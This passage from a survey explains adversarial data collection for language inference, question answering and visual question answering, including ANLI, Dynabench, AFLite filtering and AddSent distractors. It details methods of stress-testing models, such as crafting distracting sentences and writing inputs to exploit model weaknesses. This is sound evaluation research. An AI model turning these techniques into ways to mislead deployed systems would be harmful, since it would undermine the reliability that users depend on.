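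Having other people check the examples also mattered more as the models improved. They confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1, but only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. Between the first two rounds, confirmed errors fell from 18.33% of examples to 8.07%, while unconfirmed ones fell only from 11.35% to 8.52%. A better model makes fewer real mistakes, but the writers keep making their own, so a larger share of the apparent errors is spurious. Without the check, about half of the "hard" items in the later rounds would have had doubtful labels.

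Agreement on the items in ANLI's development and test sets was about as good as in ordinary datasets. Nie and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 for the three rounds, against 0.70 for SNLI. ANLI's values are somewhat inflated because an item could enter those sets only if two verifiers had agreed with the writer.

### What the validated error rate measures

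The validated error rate counts both failed and successful attempts, so researchers can use it to compare models, but only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult.

Round 3 did not meet the second condition. Its model had more training data than the one in round 2, yet the validated error rate rose from 8.07% to 8.60%. The new kinds of text probably account for the rise, rather than a weaker model, because the rate fell to 6.92% on Wikipedia passages, which both rounds used.

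Nie and colleagues also raised the writers' pay as the rounds got harder, and some writers may have improved with practice. A question-answering contest, DADC (2022), shows more clearly how much skill can matter. Teams wrote questions to fool a model, and the team with the highest validated error rate won. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, describe the systematic, linguistically informed approach that put their team in first place, with an error rate of 62% before validation. A year earlier, Kiela and colleagues had reported a validated rate of 33.74% on question-answering data. The figures are not directly comparable, since validation would lower the 62% and the models may have differed. Still, the gap fits the prediction by Kiela and colleagues that expert linguists would fool models far more often than crowd workers do.

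The rate also counts each attempt separately, while a determined person can keep trying. Suppose that every try in an ANLI job has the same chance of producing an apparent error, whatever happened before. In round 1, a writer with five tries would get one in

$$1 - (1 - 0.2968)^5 \approx 83\%$$

of jobs. Since 62% of apparent errors passed the check, about 51% of jobs would end in a verified error. The same calculation for round 2, with ten tries, gives about 41%. The validated error rate fell by more than half between the two rounds, but a writer who could try ten times would still have succeeded in two jobs out of five.

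### What made the items hard

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, analysed the examples the writers produced. A linguist with ten years' experience of such analysis read all 3,200 development items and recorded which kinds of inference a person needs to reach the correct label. The scheme had 40 types, grouped under a few broad headings, and the work took several hundred hours. An item could have several types, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

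| Type of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical: dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic: negation, comparison, idioms, word meanings | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference: which person or thing a word stands for | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky: wordplay, reordered sentences, what a speaker implies | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning: outside facts, judgments of plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

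A second linguist coded 200 of the items. The two linguists agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad types and 75% of those about the finer ones. Williams and colleagues take 50% as chance agreement, but chance agreement is much higher for a type that applies to few items, because both coders usually leave it out. The 75% figure therefore overstates the reliability of the finer types.

In every round, the examples most often required outside knowledge. A news report from round 3 describes a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost. The correct label for the hypothesis "The Lamppost was stationary" is entailment, but the model chose neutral. People can easily infer the answer because they know that lampposts don't move, though this is not stated in the report.

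An item from round 2 combines several types. Its passage is about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis reads "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The writer's label was entailment, but the model chose contradiction. To agree with the writer, a reader has to notice that two films share the title, know that the year is 2019, and subtract each film's release year from it.

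That label is no longer correct. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows the date could be marked wrong for a correct answer. Williams and colleagues noticed the same problem in an item about the age of a television film, and marked such cases as ambiguous. Overall, they found about 3% of items ambiguous, and the linguist disagreed outright with the labels of another 2 to 3%.

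The share of numerical items halved between rounds 2 and 3, which seems to reflect the new sources of passages in round 3. Williams and colleagues put the numerical share at 39.7% for Wikipedia passages, 17.2% for news and 3.5% for fiction. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and most of the new passages did not. Combined with the figures for each round, the breakdown by source implies that about 40% of the Wikipedia items in round 3 still relied on numbers, the same share as in round 1. Williams and colleagues suggest that the small drop between rounds 1 and 2 occurred because RoBERTa had learned to handle numbers, so writers had to look for other weaknesses. This does not explain the larger drop, since numerical errors on Wikipedia text seem to have become rarer only at the same rate as other errors.

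Across all the models that Williams and colleagues tested, reference items were the hardest broad type, followed by tricky and reasoning items. The differences were moderate. The RoBERTa model from round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.52 on numerical items and 0.41 on reference items.

### Guards against bias

Writers' habits, which left clues in SNLI's hypotheses, and the quirks of the model in the loop can each make a dataset easier or narrower than it looks. Nie and colleagues took several precautions against these problems, and their results can be used to check whether some of those precautions worked.

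Nie and colleagues reserved certain writers for the ANLI test set. None of these writers' work appears in the training data, so a model cannot score well on their items by learning their style. RoBERTa, trained on ANLI and the older datasets together, scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the reserved writers' part. BERT scored 49.3% and 44.2%. Versions of the same models not trained on ANLI scored almost identically on both: 31.1% and 31.4% for RoBERTa, and 19.8% and 19.9% for BERT. The reserved writers' items were therefore no harder for those versions, so the gap of four or five points after training suggests that the models learned some habits of the writers in the training data, although Nie and colleagues consider the gap negligible.

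In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues also guarded against quirks of a single network by training several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points. The system picked one at random for each try, so a trick that worked on only one copy would often fail on the next attempt. But the copies shared a design and training data, so writers could still exploit weaknesses they had in common.

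The pay scheme also discouraged writers from fooling the model with mislabelled or unintelligible hypotheses. They received a bonus for each example that fooled it, but only after other people had confirmed the label.

Writing examples to fool a model should discourage the old clues. If "not" always signals a contradiction in SNLI, a model trained on SNLI will have learned this, and a writer who uses "not" that way will fail to fool it. Nie and colleagues tested for such clues by training RoBERTa on hypotheses without their passages. When trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI data, it scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three ANLI test sets, which is no better than guessing, so the clues it had learned from the older datasets did not help on ANLI.

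After training on ANLI as well, the same kind of hypothesis-only model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. The new hypotheses therefore also contain clues to the label, though weaker ones than SNLI's, where the model scored 71.4%. In rounds 2 and 3, a model that could also read the passages did only about two points better. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the test sets, and they accept that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses. Both can be true, because writers trying to fool the current model have reason to avoid clues it already uses, but not habits of phrasing it hasn't yet learned.

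### Dynabench and what became of it

Facebook's AI researchers turned the procedure into a public platform, Dynabench, in September 2020. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argues that how easily people can fool a system is a better sign of its quality than a score on a fixed test set. Anyone with a web browser could take part. Writers saw the model's response immediately and could also see which words had influenced it most.

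Kiela and colleagues started with four tasks: language inference, question answering, hate speech detection, and sentiment analysis (classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral). Each project adapted the loop. The sentiment researchers compared writers who started from a blank page with writers who edited a sentence from a real review. Editing worked better because the writers usually changed a great deal and produced more varied sentences. The hate speech project replaced crowd workers with trained analysts. In later rounds, the analysts also made small edits to about half of the entries to reverse the correct label, so that a model could not succeed by reacting to the general topic. In the fourth round of the inference task, writers tried to fool two models of different designs, which addressed the weakness of using only copies of RoBERTa.

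Validated error rates on the four tasks ranged from 33.24% for inference to 43.90% for hate speech. The inference rate is much higher than the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues reported over their three rounds. The Dynabench total is only about 1,000 examples larger than ANLI, too few to raise the rate to 33%. The two papers must have counted differently, so neither rate should be used as a baseline for the other.

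The method costs more than ordinary collection. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They expected the cost to rise as models improved, but hoped the data would stay useful for longer. They also acknowledged that writers might concentrate on the newest model's weaknesses while that model got worse at examples from earlier rounds, so they recommended testing every model on all rounds. They had no real answer to the problem that a loop can include only current models, so its examples may be a poor test of later ones.

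Sam Bowman, one of the researchers behind SNLI, addressed this last problem in a keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022). Bowman endorsed using the loop to collect training data, find out when models fail and compare models live, but not to build fixed test sets for judging future models.

Dynabench later moved to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its tests of computer hardware. By the time MLCommons announced a working group for it, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 contributed examples. MLCommons then merged this group with DataPerf, a project that evaluates training and test data. The merged group still describes the human-and-model loop as its central idea. Its objectives, published in MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, include finding a sustainable way to fund ongoing research and deciding how to manage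 Dynabench as a product.

Researchers have also used the Dynabench software to label existing text, with no attempt to fool a model. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) modified it so that volunteers could mark the language of each line of a web page. More than eighty people took part, and collection for the published version ended in November 2025.

### Filtering an existing pool

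Researchers can also collect examples that a model gets wrong by filtering a large pool, without asking people to write examples meant to fool it. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple version of this method, with one classifier and one pass, to separate out the "hard" part of SNLI. Later methods repeat the filtering.

SWAG, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2018, asks a model to choose the most likely continuation of a scene from four options. The correct option comes from a real video caption, and the wrong ones come from a large pool generated by a language model. To select the wrong endings, the researchers trained a classifier on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, then ran it on the rest. They replaced the wrong endings it spotted easily with harder ones from the pool. They repeated this with new splits of the data until the classifier stopped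 doing well, and then people checked the result. BERT, which appeared soon afterwards, came close to human accuracy on SWAG, so in 2019 Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag in the same way, with a better text generator and BERT as the classifier.

AFLite, a method that Ronan Le Bras and colleagues described in 2020, removes whole items instead of replacing wrong answers. A language model first converts each item into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple linear classifiers, each on a different random portion of the items, and tests each one on the items it has not seen. Every item gets a score:

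$$\text{predictability} = \frac{\text{times a classifier got the item right}}{\text{times the item was held out of training}}.$$

An item that was held out 20 times and predicted correctly 18 times scores 0.9. It probably contains a surface clue, since a simple classifier nearly always gets it right. AFLite deletes the most predictable items, recalculates the scores for the rest and repeats this until few items score above a set threshold.

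Filtering takes much less work than the loop and can handle hundreds of thousands of items. But it can only find failures already in the pool, so it cannot invent a pun on two films with the same title, as a person can after seeing several plainer hypotheses fail. It also doesn't yield anything like a validated error rate, because no one has tried to fool the model and failed.

Both methods tend to collect wrong labels. Suppose 200 items in a pool of 10,000 are mislabelled, and a model agrees with the given label on 90% of the sound items and 10% of the mislabelled ones. A filter that keeps the model's apparent failures will retain 980 sound items and 180 mislabelled ones. The mislabelled share rises from 2% of the pool to nearly 16% of the filtered set, and a better model would raise it further. ANLI's verifiers removed many such cases, and a filtered dataset needs the same kind of check.

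## Question answering: from inserted sentences to questions written against a model

A question-answering item has a passage, a question and an answer, and a test can change one of these without changing the others. Researchers can therefore build tests that fall between a pixel attack and a dataset like ANLI, either by inserting a sentence into the passage or by keeping the passage and having people write a new question about it.

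### A distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage and left the question and reference answer unchanged. For example, John Elway is the correct answer to a question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. To that passage they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF, a strong question-answering network at the time, answered correctly without the added sentence but answered "Jeff Dean" with it.

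Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps. Suppose the question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types. Here it picks "Central Park".
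3. About 50 grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the English, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then runs the model on each remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no versions remain, it leaves the item unchanged.

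The new sentence doesn't change the correct answer because it is about something else. What NBC does abroad doesn't affect which ABC division handles domestic distribution. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

No norm describes this change, because its size has little to do with whether the correct answer stays the same. Replacing one city's name in a passage can change the correct answer, while adding a ten-word sentence about another city does not. A limit on edited words loose enough to allow the added sentence would also allow thousands of edits that make the reference answer wrong. AddSent instead restricts what the added text can mean, and people have to judge whether it complies.

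Across sixteen published models, AddSent lowered the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of an item. If five groups of people answer the same question, one group may well answer wrongly by chance. Jia and Liang therefore also tested AddOneSent, which adds one approved sentence at random without querying the model. In this fairer comparison, people scored 89.2, which is 3.4 points below their original score. The models averaged about 47, so they still lost over eight times as many points.

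AddSent is a weak search because it chooses among at most five sentences. A stronger method, AddAny, drops the requirement of grammar and searches for any ten words that lower the model's F1, using the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. It produces gibberish full of words from the question. AddAny lowered the average F1 of four models to 6.7, compared with 31.3 for AddSent. However, its word strings are much more specific to one model than AddSent's sentences, which transferred well between models. The strings that brought a single BiDAF network down to 4.8 left the other three models at 46 to 61.

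Jia and Liang contrast these failures with those in image attacks. A pixel attack exploits oversensitivity, where the model changes its answer although the picture's content stays the same. AddSent exploits what they call overstability. The model treats a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC because most of the words match. When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model's new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. Only 27.3% of people's errors came from that sentence.

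Models were fooled less often on short questions, because changing one word of a short question can leave the distractor sentence with little resemblance to the question. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) traces the pattern to individual words by measuring how much each word of the question contributed to a model's answer. In 100 AddSent examples, the distractor worked when it changed a meaningful word that had contributed little to the answer, and failed when it lacked a word that had contributed heavily.

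### Training against the distractor

Training a model on AddSent's sentences may improve its performance only on AddSent. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with unedited distractors in the training data, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the test slightly, using different fake answers and putting the distractor at the start of the passage. The retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) explains that the distractor had always come last in training, so the model had learned to ignore the last sentence. The paper's remedy is to insert distractors at random positions.

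This makes later reports of success hard to interpret. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA-base, a fairly small language model. Its exact-match score was 85.46% on SQuAD and 68.90% under AddSent. After training on a mix with one fifth AddSent examples, it scored 89.97% and 88.43%, so the gap nearly vanished. But the test distractors came from the same procedure as the training ones. The model may also have trained on questions that were later in its test. One of the training mixes contained 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly the size of SQuAD's development set, which supplies both the paper's test questions and AddSent's. If so, the scores are weak evidence of robustness.

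Distractors also lower the accuracy of much newer models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on a graduate economics exam with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered their scores by 11 to 14 percentage points on average. Models that reason step by step by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode, though they started from a much higher score (66.5% against 44.3%). *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors more similar to the question lower accuracy further, as AddSent's design would suggest, and also make the models' reasoning longer. In tests where a model must find the answer among many documents, *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that the first tenth of the misleading documents caused a disproportionate share of the total drop in performance.

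### Questions written against three models

AddSent can only produce distractors that fit its rules. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept SQuAD's passages unchanged and had crowd workers write new questions with a model in the loop. They ran the same procedure against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, where their F1 scores were 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6, respectively. Comparing the three resulting datasets shows what changes when the model gets stronger. This is harder to see in ANLI, where Nie and colleagues changed the passages and the limit on tries as well as the model.

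The writer reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model then answers the question, and a program computes the F1 score between the two answers. If F1 is above 40%, the model wins and the writer tries again. The threshold allows for disagreement about where an answer ends. If the writer marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 80% and the model wins. But if the writer marks two words and the model returns a nine-word span that contains them, the model loses because F1 is only 36%.

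The datasets include only questions that beat the model, so their training data, unlike ANLI's, contains no failed attempts. Each of the three sets has 12,000 questions: 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. Bartolo and colleagues asked three more people to answer every development and test question, and discarded questions for which none of the three gave a matching answer.

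| Model in the loop | Attempts that beat the model | Questions that passed the human check |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 87.95% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.41% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.63% |

The first column is an apparent error rate. Multiplying the columns gives rough validated error rates of 52%, 40% and 36%. By either measure, RoBERTa was harder to beat than BiDAF, but writers still succeeded in over a third of their attempts against a model that scored 93.6 on SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the check also throws out some valid questions because they are hard.

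The kinds of questions also changed. Bartolo and colleagues sorted 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader has to do to answer them. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. For example, one passage shown to writers is about "varmints", animals hunted as pests, and mentions that wolves, once varmints, are now protected. "Which animals are now protected?" would be easy for a model that matches words, so a writer trying to beat it might instead ask which animal people may no longer shoot as a pest.

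As the model in the loop got stronger, more questions needed outside knowledge or a combination of several facts. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 in the three new sets. Answers got longer, from an average of 2.6 words to 3.2. Compared with SQuAD, all three sets had fewer questions with "when" and "how", and more with "which", "where" and "why". Fewer of the answers were dates, names or numbers, which are easy for models to identify by word type.

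Some question types became rarer again, such as comparison questions, which made up 11% of the BiDAF set but only 1% of the BERT set and 3% of the RoBERTa set. Bartolo and colleagues think BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons than the other two models, so it got them wrong more often. With only 100 questions per set, the small percentages are rough.

### How difficulty rises with the model in the loop

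The table gives F1 on the test sets for models trained only on SQuAD. Each model score is an average over ten newly trained copies, because the original copy scores only 5 to 6 F1 on the questions written against it, with no exact matches. The last row gives the human score, based on one randomly chosen person per question. The scores on ordinary SQuAD are lower than usual because Bartolo and colleagues allowed only one reference answer per question.

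| | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| One person | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Scores fall from left to right in every row. The clearest evidence that a stronger model in the loop produces harder questions is RoBERTa's drop from 64.3 on the BiDAF set to 43.5 on the BERT set. Neither set was selected for RoBERTa's failures, and people's scores on the two differ by less than two points. RoBERTa's further drop to 26.7 is harder to interpret, since the last set contains only questions that another copy of RoBERTa got wrong. BERT's score of 28.9 on that set avoids this problem and is also lower than its score on the BERT set. However, gaps of a few points mean little, since ten other copies of BERT in a separate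 experiment scored 29.4 on the BERT set instead of 35.9.

The questions also became harder for people, whose F1 fell by almost five points between the BiDAF and RoBERTa sets, even though the human check had removed more questions from the RoBERTa set. Writers facing a strong model seem to write questions that are harder in general, so some of the drop in models' scores does not reflect a weakness specific to machines, though BERT lost far more than people did between the same two sets, at over 31 points.

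These models are now outdated, and scores rose quickly once developers trained on such questions. Kiela and colleagues took the three sets as the first round of question answering on Dynabench and used a RoBERTa model trained on them and SQuAD for the next round. By 2021, the best model on Dynabench scored 77.6, 71.5 and 63.2 on the three sets. It was within a point of a single person's score on the BiDAF set but more than ten points behind on the RoBERTa set.

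### Quiz writers who can see the model's clues

The question writers for *Beat the AI* saw only the model's answers. Those for *Trick Me If You Can* could also see which words had led the model to its answers, and they were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, an American quiz competition for schools and universities, rather than ordinary crowd workers. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues ordered from hard to easy. Players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer, so a question measures both whether they know it and how early.

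The writer first chose an answer and then typed clues, while the interface showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced them. For the neural network in the study, the interface ranked words much as TextFooler does, by the estimated effect of removing them. In one example, the answer was the composer Brahms, and a clue named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, a librarian mentioned in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The system identified Brahms at once, so the writer replaced Pohl's name with a description of his job, and the system guessed Chopin. Later, "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" gave the answer away, so the writer put the title in German.

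In this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. They wrote 807 against a search system that matches the words of a question to older questions, and 406 against a neural network. They could give up and submit a question that had not fooled the model, so this dataset, unlike *Beat the AI*, includes some failures to fool it. The researchers sorted a sample of 100 by what made them hard, and some questions fell under more than one heading:

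| Source of difficulty | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a familiar clue | 38% | Suicide as a "self-inflicted method of death" |
| Clue absent from the training data | 26% | A critic's remark about the price of eggs in a play |
| Several steps of reasoning | 25% | The man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech |
| Combination of known clues | 15% | Tecumseh, identified by the battle where he died |
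| Clue suggesting the wrong type of answer | 7% | A president, introduced by his appearance in a film |
| Logic or arithmetic | 5% | The number of Spartans at Thermopylae plus 150 |

These questions were no harder for people. When Quizbowl players heard 60 of them mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions, they answered 89.7% of the adversarial ones correctly and 84.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial ones earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones. A third model, which the writers never saw, fell from 54.1% accuracy on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those written against the search system. In a live match on adversarial questions, a strong human team beat the best Quizbowl system of the time 300 to 30. The same system had earlier beaten a comparable team 475 to 200 on ordinary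 questions.

Questions written against the search system also fooled the neural models, but questions written against the neural network had little effect on the search system. One reason may be that unfamiliar clues, which a search system ignores, can mislead neural models. The evidence that the highlighting helped comes from records of the writers' edits and from interviews, with no comparison group that wrote without it. Several writers said it was most useful for revealing clues they hadn't realised were overused.

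The *Trick Me* questions were much less difficult for later models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, estimated the skill of people and models from their answers and compared how likely a skilled member of each group was to answer a question correctly. People's advantage on the *Trick Me* questions fell sharply between 2020 and 2024, to about nine percentage points. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) describes how question writers now face models that contain more knowledge and whose answers are harder to explain.

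### Writing with an assistant

One response is to give the writers a model that helps them write questions. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, built an assistant that suggests a question once the writer has highlighted an answer in the passage. The writer can accept the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some versions, the assistant also suggests the answer. Bartolo and colleagues collected 2,000 checked examples in each of twenty settings. The model that writers tried to fool was an ELECTRA model, the best on Dynabench at the time, which had already been trained on the *Beat the AI* questions.

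Every assistant in the table had trained on those same questions. "Likely" means that the assistant offered the suggestions to which it assigned the highest probability. "Hard" means that it first offered the suggestions on which the opposing model did worst.

| Setting | Median seconds per example | Validated error rate | Seconds per validated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model to beat, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 |
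| Model to beat, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Likely questions | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 |
| Hard questions | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| Likely questions and answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Hard questions and answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

Without help, a writer needed about 81 minutes for each question that truly fooled the model. Suggesting hard questions and answers cut this to 11 minutes. Suggesting only questions saved little time per example, and suggesting hard ones slowed the writers slightly, but more of the resulting questions fooled the model.

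Part of the roughly fivefold increase comes from the assistant when it offers questions that the opposing model has already failed. Even writers who had no model to beat reached 4.02% when an assistant trained only on SQuAD gave them hard suggestions, more than double the 1.86% reached by unaided writers who were trying to fool the model. A validated error rate from assisted writing therefore measures the writer and the assistant together. The unaided rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only about 37 successful questions out of 2,000, and the people who checked the examples agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46).

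### What each test holds fixed

AddSent allows the most direct comparison, because each altered item has an original with the same question and answer. If a model answers the original correctly but the altered version wrongly, the added sentence is almost certainly the cause. Newly written questions have no matching originals, so a low score on them may reflect a weakness of the model, harder questions or an unfamiliar kind of question. Human scores help separate these explanations, but the tests differ in how well they control how hard the questions are for people.

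| Test | Passage | Question | Correct answer | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | One sentence added | Same | Same | Nearly the same with a random distractor |
| AddAny | Ten arbitrary words added | Same | Same | Not measured |
| *Beat the AI* | Same | New | Chosen by the writer | Rises with the model in the loop |
| *Trick Me If You Can* | None | New | Chosen before writing | About the same as ordinary questions |
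| *Models in the Loop* | New passages, left unaltered | New, often suggested | Chosen by the writer or suggested | Three people check each item |

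## Images: questions people ask and photographs people select

In *Beat the AI*, writers wrote new questions about unchanged passages. Researchers have also collected new questions about photographs and searched the web for photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Neither method alters the pixels. The failures mostly involve counting, reading, small objects and unusual surroundings, which pixel attacks are not designed to test.

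### AdVQA

The question about the brand of the television comes from AdVQA, which Sheng and colleagues collected on Dynabench. Published figures for the dataset differ because it grew from 28,522 questions in the June 2021 preprint to 46,807 in the conference paper later that year.

The photographs are everyday scenes from COCO, the collection that VQA v2 also uses. The model was MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 VQA Challenge. A writer typed a question, read the model's answer and decided whether it was wrong. The job ended when the writer found a wrong answer or had asked at least ten questions, though writers could skip a photograph after three failures. They could use a magnifier to inspect small details. Two validators then judged the model's answer and whether the question was valid, and a third broke ties. Ten people answered each question that passed. They could mark it "unanswerable",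 and the researchers mixed in questions with known answers to catch careless workers.

In the preprint by Sheng and colleagues, writers asked 75,669 questions and claimed to have fooled the model with 43.71% of them. Validators confirmed that 37.69% of all the questions had fooled it. The conference paper reports 208,932 questions, with 40.94% claimed and 36.17% confirmed. Validators upheld about 86% of the writers' claims in the preprint, compared with about half in the later rounds of ANLI, perhaps because people agree more easily on the brand of a television than on whether a hypothesis is neutral.

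Sheng and colleagues compare their validated error rate with ANLI's 9.52% and conclude that models are much easier to fool in visual question answering. There are good reasons to expect this. An inference model chooses among three labels and is sometimes right by luck, whereas a visual model has thousands of possible answers. Most visual models of the time also chose from a fixed list of common answers, and a standard list covered only 77.2% of the preprint's validation questions. For example, all ten people asked what is written on the side of a boat answered "sanssouci", which was not on the list. The visual model was also weaker to begin with, scoring 73.56% on VQA v2, while the BERT model in ANLI's first round had scored 91.3% on SNLI. Finally, an AdVQA writer could ask about anything in the photograph, whereas an ANLI writer had to produce a hypothesis with an assigned label.

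However, the difference between the two tasks is probably smaller than the gap between their rates. ANLI's rate was 18.33% in round 1, before its models had trained on adversarial examples. If Sheng and colleagues calculated their rate as Kiela and colleagues did on Dynabench, where the rate for inference was 33.24%, the two tasks have nearly the same rate. Writers also needed similar amounts of time per confirmed error, an average of 226 seconds in AdVQA's preprint and 199 seconds in ANLI's first round.

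The finished dataset was very hard for the models of 2021. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the VQA v2 scores come from the preprint.

| | VQA v2 | AdVQA, preprint | AdVQA, conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 91.18 | 89.01 |
| Most common answer for each question type | not given | 27.39 | 31.86 |
| BERT, question only | 39.47 | 26.90 | 30.24 |
| ResNet-152, photograph only | 26.37 | 10.85 | 20.59 |
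| VisualBERT | 70.37 | 28.70 | 31.96 |
| UNITER, large version | 73.57 | 26.94 | 29.66 |
| M4C, which reads text in images | 67.66 | 33.52 | 36.57 |

Apart from the M4C model in the table, the models that used both the photograph and the question scored 25 to 29% in the preprint and 28 to 34% in the conference paper. They included a newly trained copy of the model in the loop, which scored 26.64% in the preprint. BERT, which was not given the photograph, matched or beat several of these models, as did a rule that always answers "no" to yes/no questions, "2" to questions about numbers and "unanswerable" to everything else.

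Despite these comparisons, the photographs did help on some questions. In the preprint, VisualBERT scored 17.66% on questions that asked for neither yes/no nor a number, nearly twice BERT's 9.25%. On yes/no questions, it scored 55.51%, well below the 62.28% for always answering "no". That result is probably due in part to how the questions were chosen. If a model answers "yes" too often, writers who look for its mistakes will collect many questions whose answer is "no".

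The questions show more clearly what the models could not do. Questions about numbers made up 12% of VQA v2 and 42% of the preprint's test set. The most frequent questions included "what time is it", "how many people are there" and "what does the sign say". A program that extracts text from images found the answer to 15.4% of the validation questions in the preprint and 11.1% in the conference paper. M4C uses such a program, and it did best on AdVQA although several other models beat it on VQA v2. Sheng and colleagues think this is probably because it can read text in images. The evidence is only suggestive, because M4C differs from the other models in other ways and also did best on questions about numbers.

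People do not always agree on the answer to a counting question. Of the ten people asked how many people were visible in one room, five said 6, three said 7, one said 5 and one said 8. Under the usual scoring rule, a model gets full marks for either 6 or 7. Such cases seem uncommon, since at least three people gave the same answer to 97.7% of the preprint's validation questions, compared with 93.4% for VQA v2.

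Failing to read or count is different from being sensitive to pixel noise. A pixel attack makes a correct answer wrong, but a model that calls the LG television a Samsung is already wrong. That model might be perfectly stable, giving the same answer for every image within the attack's norm bound, and still be unable to read the logo. The remedies also differ. A text reader or a sharper image might let a model answer "LG", while VILLA, which had perturbation training, did no better on AdVQA than its counterpart UNITER.

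Newer models do better on AdVQA, but at least one small model still scores far below people. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, an open Google model with about three billion parameters, on 10,000 AdVQA questions. It scored 30.46% as released and 49.82% after fine-tuning on VQA v2. On VQA v2's validation set, the fine-tuned model scored 86.29%, slightly above the 84.73% that Sheng and colleagues reported for people. On the conference paper's AdVQA validation set, which also has 10,000 questions, people scored 88.46%, almost 39 points above the fine-tuned model's AdVQA score.

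Part of that gap may come from image size. Huang and colleagues used the version of PaliGemma that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, a resolution that can make small lettering illegible. PaliGemma's score is also a poor guide to how well the strongest models of 2026 perform. On VisRO, a different visual test, *AdaLoop* (2026) reports 12.9% for PaliGemma 2, the successor model, but 86.1% for Gemini 4 Argon and 82.2% for GPT-6 Astra on a tenth of the items.

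### Adversarial VQA

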